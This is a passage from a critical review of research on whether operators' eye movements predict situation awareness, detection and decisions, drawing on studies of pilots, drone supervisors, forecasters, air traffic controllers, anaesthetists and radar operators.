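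Without autothrust, the flying pilots looked more at speed and engine parameters. When they also lost the flight director, they looked less at attitude and more at their deviation from the path. The pilots with more automation therefore spent more time on the attitude indicator, the opposite of what Jarvis found. This is probably because the flight director shows its steering cues on that instrument and a pilot flying by hand has to follow them, whereas an autopilot follows them itself. In both studies, pilots looked at the information they needed for the tasks they still had to do.

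Mercier and colleagues worry that pilots who follow the cues may lose track of the speed and path readings the cues are based on, and may struggle if the cues are wrong. But without automation, workload in their study was much higher and 5 of the 20 pilots had to abandon the approach.

The monitoring pilots showed no significant change in their dwell times across the three levels. Zaal's first officers, who were also monitoring, likewise showed no significant change when the flight director was switched on or off. With samples of about 20, the studies could easily have missed a modest effect.

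### Supervising aircraft that fly themselves

Supervisors of delivery drones have even less flying to do. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), six pilots from the drone company Wing each supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas–Fort Worth in two one-hour sessions. The drones flew themselves, and the pilots mainly had to decide whether to pause deliveries because a crewed aircraft came too close or the weather turned bad.

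The operators had four displays. Of the fixations on those displays, 67% were on the one showing crewed air traffic, 29% on the delivery interface, 4% on the weather report and less than 1% on a chat window. About a quarter of all fixations were elsewhere. When these are included, the traffic display received 49% of fixations and the delivery interface 21%.

Drone pilots looked mostly at the traffic display, which showed other people's aircraft. They rarely had to intervene with their own drones, but they used that display to decide whether to pause the whole operation, so it had high value in SEEV terms.

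The first session had about 30 drones in the air at a time and the second had about 76. The delivery interface's share of all fixations fell from 23% in the first session to 19% in the second, while the traffic display's share rose from 44% to 54%. The number of drones may have had little to do with this, since every pilot did the busier session second. Many said they had been unsure what to expect in the first session, and they may have learned where to look by the second.

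Operators also shifted their gaze within the traffic display. In the busier session, a crewed aircraft appeared in a part of the map that they had rarely looked at before. Fixations there tripled compared with the first quiet period.

### Phase, role and experience

Where pilots need to look changes during a flight. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reviews a study in which Dehais and colleagues (2017) recorded 12 airline crews on a night approach. At 200 feet, air traffic control told the crews to abandon the landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. The pilots looked outside about 40% of the time during the final approach but less than 5% of the time during the go-around, so an average over the whole flight would not have described either phase accurately.

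Where pilots looked also depended on their role. During the go-around, the flying pilots spent about 70% of their time on airspeed, attitude and altitude, while the monitoring pilots spread their gaze more widely, with shorter glances. Mercier's group found the same tendency with stationary entropy, which averaged 2.06 bits for monitoring pilots and 1.93 for flying pilots, out of a maximum of 2.32 for five areas.

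Sarter concludes from the reviewed studies that the two pilots' gaze patterns complement each other during take-off and go-arounds but are similar during an approach, which fits Jarvis's results. This also suggests that crews divide their attention better when procedures give the two pilots clearly different work. In a go-around, for example, one pilot steers while the other handles the flaps, landing gear and radio.

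Flying without a second pilot also changes where pilots look. Faulhaber and colleagues (2022) had ten pilots fly an A320 simulator with and without a monitoring pilot. When alone, the pilots spent more time looking at secondary instruments, such as the radio panel, and less at the primary ones. Their glances outside were shorter.

The effect of experience is less clear. Lounis and colleagues (2021) compared 16 professional pilots with 16 novices on manual landings. The professionals made shorter and more frequent visits to the instruments and included more of them in their scan. Harris and colleagues (2023) found an apparently opposite pattern among 18 airline pilots in a virtual-reality simulator, where the more experienced pilots made fewer fixations and had lower entropy. But this study included no novices. People who have never flown may not know which instruments to include, while airline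 pilots know them all and may get better at skipping the ones they don't need. Either way, a wide scan is not a reliable sign of expertise.

Recent practice may matter as well as total experience. Haslbeck and Zhang (2017) had 51 pilots fly a manual approach after the autopilot and flight director failed. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice at flying by hand, devoted 32% of their attention to the attitude indicator. Short-haul pilots divided theirs more evenly, with 26% on attitude and 25% on heading. But the two groups also flew different aircraft, the A340 and the A320, which may explain some of the difference.

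### How small a share is enough?

A row of short labels at the top of the primary flight display shows what the automation is doing, such as climbing or holding an altitude. These flight mode annunciations matter because a pilot who is wrong about the mode will be surprised by what the aircraft does next.

Björklund and colleagues (2006) checked whether pilots look at the labels when they change. As Sarter describes the study, 12 professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator with Boeing 737 displays. The flights took about an hour and included 418 mode changes. The pilots looked at the labels within 10 seconds after 47% of the changes and between 10 and 20 seconds after another 13%. They never looked at them to check the remaining 40%. Flying pilots checked 56% of changes and monitoring pilots 65%. It made no significant difference whether a pilot or the automation had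 triggered the change.

Some of the looks that followed a change may have been routine. In a study by Dill and Young (2015), flying pilots looked at the mode labels about once every 9.5 seconds and monitoring pilots once every 4.1 seconds. At those rates, pilots would look at the labels within 10 seconds of most changes through routine scanning alone. Björklund's pilots must have looked much less often, at least around the changes they missed.

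Airlines have tried to enforce these checks by having pilots announce each mode change aloud. ACT ARC, a committee that advises the US Federal Aviation Administration on airline training, reported in 2016 that operators found this a burden. Crews missed call-outs when busy, and some thought it counterproductive to announce changes they had expected. SEEV would similarly predict that crews are less likely to look at a change they expect, since it offers little new information.

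Pilots would not need to spend far more of their time looking at the labels to check every change. Sarter counts the 418 changes over twelve flights, which is about 35 an hour, so a one-second look at each would take only 1% of the hour. The timing of the looks in Björklund's study is worrying, since pilots left 40% of the changes unchecked.

The drone pilots' weather report is a similar case. It received only 3% of all fixations, but it stayed the same for the first 52 minutes of each session, so the pilots would have learned nothing by looking at it more. Almost half of those fixations came in the last ten minutes, when a report of bad weather appeared. Even so, a few pilots had not paused deliveries when the researchers questioned them a couple of minutes later, probably because they hadn't noticed the new report.

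Operators can also have good reason to spend only a small share of their time looking at a display and still miss important changes. Grundgeiger's anaesthetists spent less than 1% of their time looking at the monitoring equipment while they inserted the breathing tube. This was hardly careless, since they had to watch what they were doing. During that time, however, the patient's heart rate dropped from 74 to 51 beats a minute, and only 13 of the 61 anaesthetists noticed. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest making such changes more salient or having another member of staff watch for them. They don't recommend that anaesthetists look away from the patient more often.

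## Do gaze measures predict scores on tests of situation awareness?

People who look longer at relevant information tend to score a little higher on tests of situation awareness. The link is weak in most studies, and in some it disappears or reverses when the task is harder. Researchers have rarely tested the link in people using an automated decision aid, but one group did so with weather forecasters.

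### Forecasters with a flood-risk overlay

In *Investigating the Relationship between Eye Movements and Situation Awareness in Weather Forecasting*, Argyle, Gourley and colleagues (2020) recorded the gaze of 18 professional forecasters with an average of 19 years' experience. The forecasters had up to seven minutes to review data from a storm and identify the areas at high risk of flash flooding. The researchers split each of three real storms from 2015 into two parts and made an aid available in only one part.

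The display had four panels:

| Panel | What it showed | Average time fixated |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | Rain and storms, updated every two minutes | 65 s |
| Streamflow | Simulated water flow, adjusted for the size of the area drained | 53 s |
| Flood guidance | Rainfall as a ratio of the amount that could fill rivers to their banks | 44 s |
| Rainfall rarity | How many years usually pass between rainfalls this heavy | 43 s |

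The aid drew white outlines around areas of at least ten square kilometres where the flood-guidance ratio had reached 1. Forecasters could therefore check the aid against the raw data in the flood-guidance panel. The outlines appeared on the streamflow panel so that forecasters could see whether the two ways of judging the risk agreed.

After each part, the forecasters took a freeze-probe test modelled on SAGAT. For some questions, they recalled values from earlier in the storm. For others, they clicked on a blank map to mark where conditions at that moment were associated with flash flooding, or where they expected flooding in the next two hours. Clicks closer to the right place scored higher.

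Forecasters made more fixations when the aid was available, averaging 148 per panel compared with 123 without it. They looked at the streamflow panel least when it had no outlines and longer when it did. But their awareness scores hardly differed, at 0.34 with the aid and 0.33 without it (p = 0.83), and scores did not differ significantly at any of the three levels of awareness.

Argyle and colleagues suggest that the aid did no harm because they had told the forecasters to treat it as support, not as a definitive prediction. The aid did not help either, because its outlines repeated information from the flood-guidance panel, so a forecaster who had already read that panel learned little from them.

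The researchers then used regression to test whether gaze predicted the overall awareness score. They began with a long list of possible predictors and used forward selection, which adds one predictor at a time as long as each improves the model enough. The resulting equation was

awareness = b₀ + 0.0019 × seconds on the rarity panel − 0.00064 × fixations on the radar panel + scenario effect

The regression model's adjusted R² was 0.28, so it explained about 28% of the variation in scores after correcting for the number of predictors. Argyle and colleagues concluded that fixation time and fixation count are appropriate indicators of awareness in forecasting.

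The results don't support that conclusion well. Much of the 28% came from the scenario rather than gaze. Working on the New Jersey storm raised the predicted score by 0.14, as much as 74 extra seconds on the rarity panel would have. The published F statistics imply that the scenario accounted for about 26% of the variation that the other predictors left unexplained, and time on the rarity panel for about 10%. The scenario may have mattered because some storms were harder or because forecasters knew some regions better. One participant had worked extensively in the region of the Indiana storm.

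The number of fixations on the radar was not a significant predictor (p = 0.20), although the paper's discussion lists it as one. Its coefficient was negative, so forecasters who fixated the radar more often scored slightly lower, if anything.

The remaining measure, time on the rarity panel, only just reached significance (p = 0.049). This panel showed neither the aid nor the raw data behind it, and the researchers were surprised by the link. They had considered three gaze measures for each of the four panels. If none of those 12 measures were related to awareness and all were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. The link could also be real but indirect. The rarity panel was an experimental product, and forecasters who took the time to study it may have been better at the job in other ways.

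The regression was also based on little data. Eighteen forecasters each worked through six parts, which should have given 108 recordings, but only 68 had enough usable gaze data, and the published statistics imply that the regression used 43. Some forecasters contributed more than one of these recordings, and the researchers did not test the equation on new people.

### Drivers and air traffic controllers

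A more direct test is to ask people about a particular object and measure how long they looked at it. Moore (2009), in *Comparison of Eye Movement Data to Direct Measures of Situation Awareness*, did this in two studies, one with drivers and one with air traffic controllers. Later researchers mostly cite the results from a short 2010 paper by Moore and Gugerty.

In the first study, 15 students watched 30-second scenes from the driver's seat of a simulated car. In two-thirds of the scenes, another car did something potentially hazardous, such as tailgating or weaving. The students then saw a map of the cars' final positions and had to pick out the car responsible. Some students also had to repeat phrases from a language lesson while they watched, to simulate a phone call.

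Students without the language lesson picked the right car 69% of the time, compared with 39% for students with the lesson. Those without the lesson had looked at the hazard for 49% of its duration when they were right and 28% when they were wrong. For those with the lesson, the figures were 32% and 27%, which was not a significant difference, perhaps because they could look at the car while attending to the lesson.

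Even without the lesson, it is unclear whether looking led to noticing or noticing led to looking. Looking at a car helps a driver notice that it is weaving, but a driver who has noticed will also keep watching it. Either would produce the same correlation. The direction doesn't matter much for estimating awareness, but it does for training, because making people look longer may not make them notice more.

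The total number of fixations on the scene predicted correct answers less consistently. Students who answered correctly made fewer fixations than those who answered incorrectly when there were four other cars on the road, but more when there were seven. Moore suggests that in light traffic the students with few fixations had found the hazard and kept looking at it, while the others were still searching.

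In the second study, 16 certified controllers directed simulated traffic around Los Angeles, but equipment problems left usable data from only 11. Eight or nine minutes into each scenario, Moore paused the traffic and asked ten questions about each of three aircraft. Seven questions concerned the aircraft's current state, such as its altitude, and three concerned its future, such as where it would land.

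Controllers knew more about an aircraft if they had spent a larger share of their time looking at its radar icon and its flight strip (a summary of its planned route and altitude). This share explained 9% of the variation in overall scores. The average length of fixations on the aircraft, the total number of fixations on the display and a measure of how clustered those fixations were explained none of it.

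This result is more credible than the one for the forecasters' rarity panel, because Moore had predicted it from the driving study. It is still small, since more than 90% of the variation in what controllers knew about an aircraft was unrelated to how long they had looked at it.

When Moore used only the last 60 seconds before the pause, gaze did not predict awareness scores. Moore attributes this to controllers building up awareness over several minutes, which is plausible for facts they need to read only once, such as an aircraft's destination. But the last minute also averaged only 116 fixations, compared with 981 over the whole period, so it gave a much noisier measure of where each controller tended to look.

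Moore also left out five of the 93 sets of answers because the controller had evidently described the wrong aircraft. Leaving them out is reasonable in a test of whether looking at an aircraft is associated with knowing about it. But confusing two aircraft is a serious failure of awareness, and the analysis can't show whether gaze would have revealed it.

### Anaesthetists and the SEEV model

Time spent looking at one object is a poor measure when a person has to divide attention among many. Grundgeiger and colleagues therefore calculated how closely the gaze of each of 61 anaesthetists matched the pattern that the SEEV model predicts for an expert. They tested whether anaesthetists with a closer match also knew more about the patient.

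The anaesthetists left the room as soon as they had inserted the breathing tube and filled in a questionnaire. Their level 1 score came from questions about the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and oxygen level during the insertion, and about whether an alarm had sounded. On average, they got just over half of the items right.

Anaesthetists whose gaze matched the model better during the insertion scored higher, but the correlation was only 0.255 (p = 0.047). With 61 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 0.5. The observed correlation may have been low partly because the anaesthetists' gaze hardly differed during that phase. They all watched the patient's mouth, and each person's gaze fitted the model well, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.89.

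The share of time spent looking at the monitoring equipment, a much simpler measure, did just as well, with a correlation of 0.257 with the level 1 score. Anaesthetists looked at this equipment for less than 1% of the phase on average, so the correlation probably depended on whether they glanced at it at all.

Time spent looking at the monitoring equipment was more strongly related (0.35) to noticing events unrelated to the patient, such as an operating light going off. Grundgeiger and colleagues found this hard to explain. It may be partly because their monitoring category included a clock, and one of the questions was whether the wall clock had changed from analogue to digital. Anaesthetists who looked up from the patient were also likely to see more of the room.

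The monitor's tone changes with the patient's heart rate, and the alarm was audible. An anaesthetist could also have learned about both by ear, which an eye tracker would not detect.

Grundgeiger and colleagues also describe widely varying results from other tasks. In a simulated resuscitation of a newborn, attention to the patient monitor correlated with SAGAT scores at 0.39, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). In a gauge-watching experiment by de Winter and colleagues, the correlation between glances at the relevant area and freeze-probe scores was only 0.10, which may reflect the weaknesses of freeze probes as much as those of gaze measures.

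### When harder tasks bring more fixations

Yiu, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Gaze behaviours, situation awareness, and cognitive workload of air traffic controllers*, compared gaze across tasks and found that people looked more in the tasks on which they scored worse. Despite the title, none of the 28 participants was a controller. The researchers chose students and staff of a university aviation department so that training and experience would not affect the results.

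In each trial, participants watched three aircraft move across a radar screen for five seconds before the display froze. In the easiest task, they saw the position of one aircraft and chose its call sign from four options. In the second, they saw a call sign and clicked where that aircraft had been. In the third, they also had to show which way it was heading. Participants did 25 trials of each task.

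Participants succeeded in 93% of trials in the call-sign task, 65% in the position task and 71% in the heading task. Yet they made more fixations and spent more time fixating in the position and heading tasks than in the call-sign task, and they rated those two tasks as more demanding. Pupil size did not differ significantly between the tasks.

Yiu and colleagues attribute the lower scores to higher workload, which may have led participants to look at aircraft without taking in the details. That is possible, but a simpler explanation for the extra looking is that participants had practised each task and probably knew which one they were doing. Clicking on an exact position requires more careful looking than recognising a call sign.

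The scores are also hard to compare. A guess in the call-sign task would be right a quarter of the time, but a click in the position task counted as correct only if it landed within about 64 pixels of the aircraft, a limit the researchers derived from the spread of the errors. Some of the gap between 93% and 65% may therefore be due to how the answers were scored.

The study shows that a rise in fixations can mean the work has become harder. Software that took more looking as a sign of greater awareness would have rated these participants as most aware in the tasks where they made the most mistakes. The study doesn't contradict Moore's, because it didn't test whether people who looked more than others on the same task knew more.

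The forecasters' scores also depended heavily on the scenario, which seems to be a general pattern. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, identified seven factors associated with awareness, the strongest being the type of task.

### Studies that used self-ratings

Some researchers compare gaze with people's ratings of their own awareness, which avoids interrupting the work. In *Situational Awareness Assessment in Flight Simulator Experiment*, van Dijk, van de Merwe and Zon (2009) used both methods to study pilots during a flight in which a fault caused a slowly growing discrepancy in the airspeed readings. The researchers observed whether and how the pilots detected it.

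The situation resembles working with a faulty decision aid, since the display looks normal but gives wrong information. Gaze is ambiguous here because a pilot who looks at the airspeed for a long time may be relying on it or may have started to doubt it. The team later concluded that eye movements alone were not enough to assess the pilots' awareness, but that eye movements and self-ratings together covered all three levels.

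Self-ratings are a doubtful remedy for this particular problem, because a pilot who hasn't noticed the fault has no reason to report low awareness.

Jiang, Chen and Kang (2021) used only self-ratings to measure situation awareness in *Correlation Evaluation of Pilots' Situation Awareness in Bridge Simulations via Eye-Tracking Technology*. They studied 13 ship pilots, who guide vessels through harbours and channels, during a qualification exam in a simulator. Each pilot took a container ship through five scenes near Shanghai: departure, sailing along a channel, meeting other ships, poor visibility and anchoring.

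Afterwards, the pilots completed an adapted version of SART. Its score is

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

where "demand" is how much attention the situation required and "supply" is how much the pilot had available. The researchers then split the pilots at the average score into a high group of seven and a low group of six. By this formula, a pilot who found the exam easy would get a higher score than one who understood the traffic equally well but found it demanding.

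According to the paper's heatmaps and conclusions, the high group looked more out of the window and the low group looked more at the electronic chart. But figures in another passage suggest the opposite, with the high group spending most of its fixation time on the chart. In the table for the departure scene, the low group had more fixations on the chart, which is consistent with the conclusions.

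Jiang and colleagues compared five gaze measures in two areas across five scenes, for a total of 50 tests. Two or three would pass the 5% threshold by chance, and the researchers also counted results at the 10% level as moderately significant. They judged that gaze could indicate awareness only when the pilots met other ships or sailed in poor visibility. In those scenes, the two groups differed significantly in the number and duration of fixations, both on the chart and through the window.

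Gaze may be more informative when the situation is demanding, because a pilot in a quiet channel can look almost anywhere without missing much. Moore found the opposite with the student drivers, whose gaze stopped predicting awareness when they had a second task. The two kinds of demand may differ, since other ships give a pilot more to look at, while a language lesson takes attention away from what the driver sees.

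Even if the differences between the ship pilots are real, they show only the way confident pilots looked around. Jiang and colleagues did not compare gaze with the examiners' marks or test what the pilots knew about the other ships. Grundgeiger and colleagues mention a study of students on a construction site in which longer dwell times and more fixations were associated with lower SART scores, so gaze is not consistently related to self-ratings either.

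### Does gaze track perception better than understanding?

Researchers have recorded gaze and awareness together more often than they have tested the link between them. In their review, *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found 16 papers that reported both eye-tracking measures and awareness scores. Grundgeiger and colleagues point out that only a few of those papers examined how measures such as dwell time or fixation count related to the scores. Yiu and colleagues cite the same review to support the view that people who spend longer gathering information from an area understand it better.

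Gaze can be expected to track level 1 better than levels 2 and 3, because an operator has to look at an altitude to read it but can work out that two aircraft will conflict while looking elsewhere. The two studies that allow a comparison give the following results. The correlation for the anaesthetists is squared to put it on the same scale as the other study's results.

| Gaze measure | What the test covered | Variation explained |
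|---|---|---|
| Time on an aircraft (Moore) | Current state | 7.4% |
| Time on an aircraft (Moore) | Future state | 3.7% |
| Evenness of time across aircraft (Moore) | Current state | 0% |
| Evenness of time across aircraft (Moore) | Future state | 33.5% |
| Match to the SEEV model (Grundgeiger and colleagues) | Level 1 | 6.5% |

As expected, the time controllers spent looking at an aircraft explained twice as much of what they knew about the present as of what they knew about the future. The anaesthetists' results also fit the expectation. An expert who did not know who had written the answers judged that 16 of the 61 anaesthetists understood the patient's condition overall, taking all three levels into account. The gaze of these 16 matched the model about as well as that of the other 45 (0.829 and 0.821), and the difference was not significant.

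Contrary to expectation, controllers who divided their looking time more equally among the aircraft did much better on questions about the future, but no better on questions about the present. This could be because planning ahead requires keeping track of how all the aircraft relate to each other. But Moore found the effect in an exploratory analysis of 31 scenario runs by 11 people. The controllers also differed little in how evenly they looked at the aircraft, so such a large effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

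Moore's questions about the future may also have been a poor test of projection. They covered where an aircraft was going and the altitude at which it would leave, which a controller could read from the flight strip and remember. Even so, time spent looking at the flight strips significantly predicted knowledge of the present, while its relationship with knowledge of the future fell just short of significance. Controllers answered 86% of the future questions correctly, which left little variation for gaze to explain.

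Other studies don't show how well gaze predicts each level of situation awareness. Argyle and colleagues scored all three levels separately but used only the average in their regression. Yiu and colleagues say their tasks test only level 1. They include the task they call heading projection, because participants only had to report where an aircraft was already heading.

The awareness tests may also make gaze look less informative than it is. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, identified 38 tools for measuring awareness and found limited evidence for the quality of most of them. An unreliable test lowers any correlation with it:

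observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of gaze measure × reliability of awareness test)

Reliability here is the correlation a measure would have with a repeat of itself. If reliability were 0.8 for the gaze measure and 0.5 for the awareness test, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up in the data as about 0.32. Grundgeiger and colleagues questioned each anaesthetist only once, but cite a recommendation of 30 to 60 probes.

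This problem is worse for the higher levels, because researchers usually ask fewer questions about them. The anaesthetists answered one question each on levels 2 and 3, and Moore asked seven questions about each aircraft's present but only three about its future. If the seven had a combined reliability of 0.7, three questions of the same quality would have a reliability of 0.5. Gaze that explained 7.4% of the variation in the current scores would then explain only 5.3% in the future scores, even if it tracked both kinds of knowledge equally well. More than half of the gap between 7.4% and 3.7% could therefore come from asking fewer questions.

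## Does gaze predict what operators detect and decide?

Employers and passengers care about whether an operator notices a problem, how fast they respond and whether they make the right decision. Awareness tests are a proxy for these outcomes, but researchers can also compare gaze with the outcomes directly. Gaze predicts detection fairly well in a simple monitoring task and decision time very well, but there is little evidence that it predicts whether a decision is correct.

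### Six dials and a space bar

De Winter and colleagues gave 86 engineering students a monitoring task that had no decision aid. Each student watched seven 90-second videos of six dials, whose pointers moved at random, some much faster than others. Students had to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed the dashed threshold line on its dial in either direction. Each video contained between 74 and 115 crossings, or about one a second.

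The researchers counted a crossing as detected if the student pressed the bar within half a second before or after it. Their gaze measure, the visual sampling score, was the share of crossings for which the student fixated the area around the dial where the crossing occurred within the same one-second window. They measured gaze relative to the crossings because the same amount of looking around can be careful scanning when many things on a display matter but distraction when few do.

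| | Dial not looked at | Dial looked at |
|---|---|---|
| Number of crossings | 18,343 | 34,284 |
| Student pressed the bar | 28.4% | 60.8% |
| Student did not press | 71.6% | 39.2% |

Across all these crossings, looking and detecting correlated at 0.31. The researchers then calculated one sampling score and one detection score for each student, and the two scores correlated at 0.78.

The two figures differ partly because chance matters much more for one crossing than for several hundred. Students who looked at the right dial still missed 39% of crossings, so knowing where someone looked leaves a lot of doubt about any single crossing. Over a whole session, much of that doubt averages out. Suppose that every student detected 60.8% of the crossings they looked at and 28.4% of the others. A student who looked at half of the crossings would then detect

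0.5 × 60.8% + 0.5 × 28.4% = 44.6%

of them, while a student who looked at 80% would detect 54.3%. Each student faced about 610 crossings, so luck would typically shift these totals by only about two percentage points. The student who looked more would almost always come out ahead.

Differences between students probably raised the 0.78 further, because a keen or well-rested student is likely to look at more of the crossings and react faster to what they see.

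A system that warns operators about missed events would have to rely on the weaker link. If it had warned students about every crossing they did not look at, 72% of the warnings would have been justified, but they would have covered only half of the missed crossings. In the other half, the student had looked at the dial within the one-second window. De Winter and colleagues accept that this may not be accurate enough for real-time feedback.

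The scoring may have made gaze look less informative than it was. Half a second leaves little time to react, so some students may have seen a crossing but pressed the space bar too late. The researchers also couldn't tell from a press which dial the student was responding to. Crossings happened about once a second, so a press meant for one dial could count as detecting a crossing on another. This may explain some of the detections on dials that the student wasn't looking at.

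The 0.78 correlation, however, comes from a task that people could hardly do without looking. The gaze and the key press also came from the same second, so the sampling score measured a step in detecting the crossing and did not predict it. A decision aid can report a fault that the operator never saw in the raw data. The operator can then respond correctly without having looked, or respond to a fault that does not exist. The 0.78 therefore overestimates how well gaze would predict who catches an aid's mistakes.

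### Was the comparison with freeze probes fair?

After each video the screen went blank, and the students drew the position of each pointer on paper. An answer counted as correct if it put the pointer on the correct side of the threshold. Students got 57.7% right, when guessing would have given 50%. They also had to say which dial they would respond to next, and they were right 17.1% of the time, which was no better than chance. On average they rated their confidence at 4 out of 10.

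The students' scores for pointer position correlated with detection at only 0.20, just short of statistical significance with 86 people. De Winter and colleagues concluded that how people looked at the dials predicted their performance better than what they remembered of the dials.

That is true of this experiment, but the comparison favoured gaze. Each student's sampling score summarised about 610 crossings, while the freeze-probe score summarised 42 answers that were either right or wrong. If every answer had an independent 57.7% chance of being right, luck alone would spread the students' scores with a standard deviation of

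√(0.577 × 0.423 ÷ 42) ≈ 7.6 percentage points

The actual standard deviation was 8.6 points, so only about a fifth of the variance in the scores can have come from real differences between students, a reliability of roughly 0.2. At that reliability, an observed correlation of 0.20 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.45. This is still well below 0.78, but the gap is much smaller than in the published figures.

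The students also had no reason to remember where a randomly moving pointer had been. The researchers acknowledge that people would probably score higher in a meaningful task, such as running a nuclear power plant, where they could group related readings and concentrate on the important ones.

### The dispute over freeze probes

The dial experiment was part of a broader case against SAGAT, in which de Winter and colleagues raised six objections. One is that people forget things while they answer the questions. Gugerty (1998) found that people forgot information about the cars around them during the 14 seconds they took to report it. Another objection is that people act on information they can't consciously report. Practised drivers, for instance, change gear without thinking.

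Endsley had replied to both points in 1995. The length of the delay had only a minor effect on SAGAT scores in Endsley's tests. Endsley also argued that people can retrieve automatically processed information from long-term memory, that multiple-choice questions make this easier, and that people who expect questions remember more. The last argument also raises a problem, because operators who memorise the display for a test may not work as they normally would.

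SAGAT also interrupts the work, which raises two further objections: people may behave differently once the task resumes, and answering questions on a form poorly reflects what it is like to be aware of a situation while dealing with it. Endsley found that interruptions, too, had only minor effects on the scores, but McGowan and Banbury (2004) found that SAGAT interruptions made people perform worse on a driving task that required them to anticipate hazards.

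The fifth objection is that freezes measure awareness at only a few moments. If an experimenter stops a 25-minute task three times, an operator can lose track of the situation and recover between two freezes without affecting the score.

The last objection matters most for people who work with decision aids. It resembles the reasoning behind SPAM that operators needn't memorise what they can look up on the display. Walker and colleagues (2009) compared ways for separated teams to communicate during a planning task and found that SAGAT scores fell as the medium became richer. Someone who relied on those scores would have given the teams a voice link without video or data. A good decision aid could lower SAGAT scores in the same way, by giving operators less to remember.

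In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, Endsley (2021) answered the critics with evidence from 243 studies. SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well, but SAGAT more often picked up differences in awareness, such as those due to training or expertise, with a sensitivity of 94% compared with 64% for SPAM. Endsley also concluded that SAGAT did not rely too much on memory or intrude on performance, whereas SPAM was intrusive in 40% of the studies that examined this.

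Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, found a serious flaw in the performance part of this analysis. Endsley had given a study the top score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was significant, no matter how many were not. The average correlations were also based only on significant and nearly significant results, so in a study of 24 people, the median size, a correlation had to reach about 0.27 to be included.

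Bakdash and colleagues calculated how easily a study could earn full marks. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of 24 people has a 41% chance of finding it significant. If the study reports three such correlations, the chance that at least one is significant rises to 79%. They then reanalysed 38 of the studies using all 241 reported correlations, and the average correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.29. Even 0.29 may be too high, because 14 of the papers mentioned testing other correlations without reporting their values.

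In a later systematic review, Bakdash et al. (2021) collected 678 correlations between situation awareness and performance from 77 papers, covering ten measures of awareness. The average correlation was 0.26, and individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* also reports a positive association with performance, which it describes as moderate.

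The critique matters because almost any test would look predictive if only its successes were counted. It affects Endsley's conclusions about memory less, though Bakdash and colleagues note a similar weakness in the evidence on intrusiveness, where non-significant effects were taken to show no effect. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), including Endsley, acknowledge in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, a study of brain recordings, that the need to freeze a simulation restricts SAGAT's use in real settings.

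An average correlation of 0.26 means that awareness scores explain about 7% of the variation in performance. Even a gaze measure that reproduced those scores perfectly would, on average, predict performance only weakly. Researchers who want to predict detection or decisions therefore have good reason to test gaze against those outcomes directly.

### Almost 10,000 radar decisions

Operators often have to judge what they have detected. Vachon and Tremblay, in *What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making*, studied such judgments with 20 students who played a naval officer watching a radar screen. The students selected an aircraft, read a list of information about it and classified it by counting how many of five cues were threatening. An aircraft with none or one was non-hostile, one with two or three was uncertain, and one with four or five was hostile. The students had no decision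 aid.

For each of the 9,719 classifications recorded, the researchers calculated three measures between selection of the aircraft and its classification: how far the gaze travelled across the screen, how long it rested on the five relevant cues, and how much the pupil widened or narrowed from its usual size. Wider pupils can be a sign of greater mental effort.

Together, the three measures explained 77.9% of the variation in how long a classification took. The distance the gaze travelled explained 65.8% on its own, time spent looking at the relevant cues added 12.0%, and pupil size added almost nothing.

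This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a longer decision gives the eyes more time to move and so nearly always produces a longer path. The time spent on the relevant cues is also part of the decision time, averaging 0.9 of the 2.8 seconds. Vachon and Tremblay accept that the result may seem obvious, but suggest that it could help software time its assistance. However, the software would need an estimate before the decision is over, and these measures cover the whole period until the student clicks.

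The same measures explained less than 1% of the variation in whether a classification was correct. Students were right 95% of the time, which left few errors to predict. When the researchers used logistic regression instead, the model labelled all 452 errors as correct decisions.

The result changed when the researchers averaged each student's measures and compared the students. The three measures then explained 45.9% of the variation in accuracy, and students whose pupils were wider while they classified aircraft made fewer mistakes. Vachon and Tremblay take this to mean that pupil size can indicate the quality of a person's decisions.

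Pupil size explained 45.7% on its own, so where and how long students looked contributed almost nothing. The pupil finding is fragile. Average accuracy was 94.9% with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, and nobody can score above 100%, so a few weak students must have accounted for much of the spread. Two or three unusual people in a group of 20 could produce such a correlation. It is also unclear what the pupil score measured, because the researchers compared each student's pupil size with that student's own average over all classifications. This should bring every student's mean change close to zero, regardless of how hard they worked.

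A measure of which cues a student had read, and what those cues showed, might have predicted accuracy better than total time on the relevant cues. Total time can be the same whether a student read all five relevant cues or looked at one for a long time. The alternative measure could identify decisions that the student had too little information to make. For example, a student who has read four cues and found all of them threatening already knows that the aircraft is hostile, but one who has read three and found only one threatening can't yet tell whether the aircraft is non-hostile or uncertain.

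### Returning to a situation that has changed

A person who supervises several vehicles cannot watch them all at once. Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton (2010), in *Single operator, multiple robots*, developed a model that uses eye movements to account for such an operator's situation awareness. Gaze suits this kind of model because it shows how recently the operator checked each vehicle.

Two of the same researchers later worked on a model of the operator's workload. *Dynamic Operator Overload* (Breslow, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2014) starts from "fan-out", the largest number of robots that one person can supervise. If a drone needs ten seconds of attention and can then fly unattended for forty, one person could in principle supervise five of them. Demand varies, however, because several drones may need help at once, and a dynamic model can take this into account. The two models concern awareness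 and a manageable workload, which are both conditions for good supervision, but an operator who meets both can still make the wrong decision about a drone.

An interruption creates a similar problem, because the situation has changed by the time the operator returns. *Decision support and vulnerability to interruption in a dynamic multitasking environment* (Hodgetts, Tremblay and colleagues, 2015) tested whether decision aids help people recover from an interruption. It used the same kind of naval simulation as the radar study, but participants also had to judge how soon hostile aircraft would reach the ship and had to fire missiles at those aircraft.

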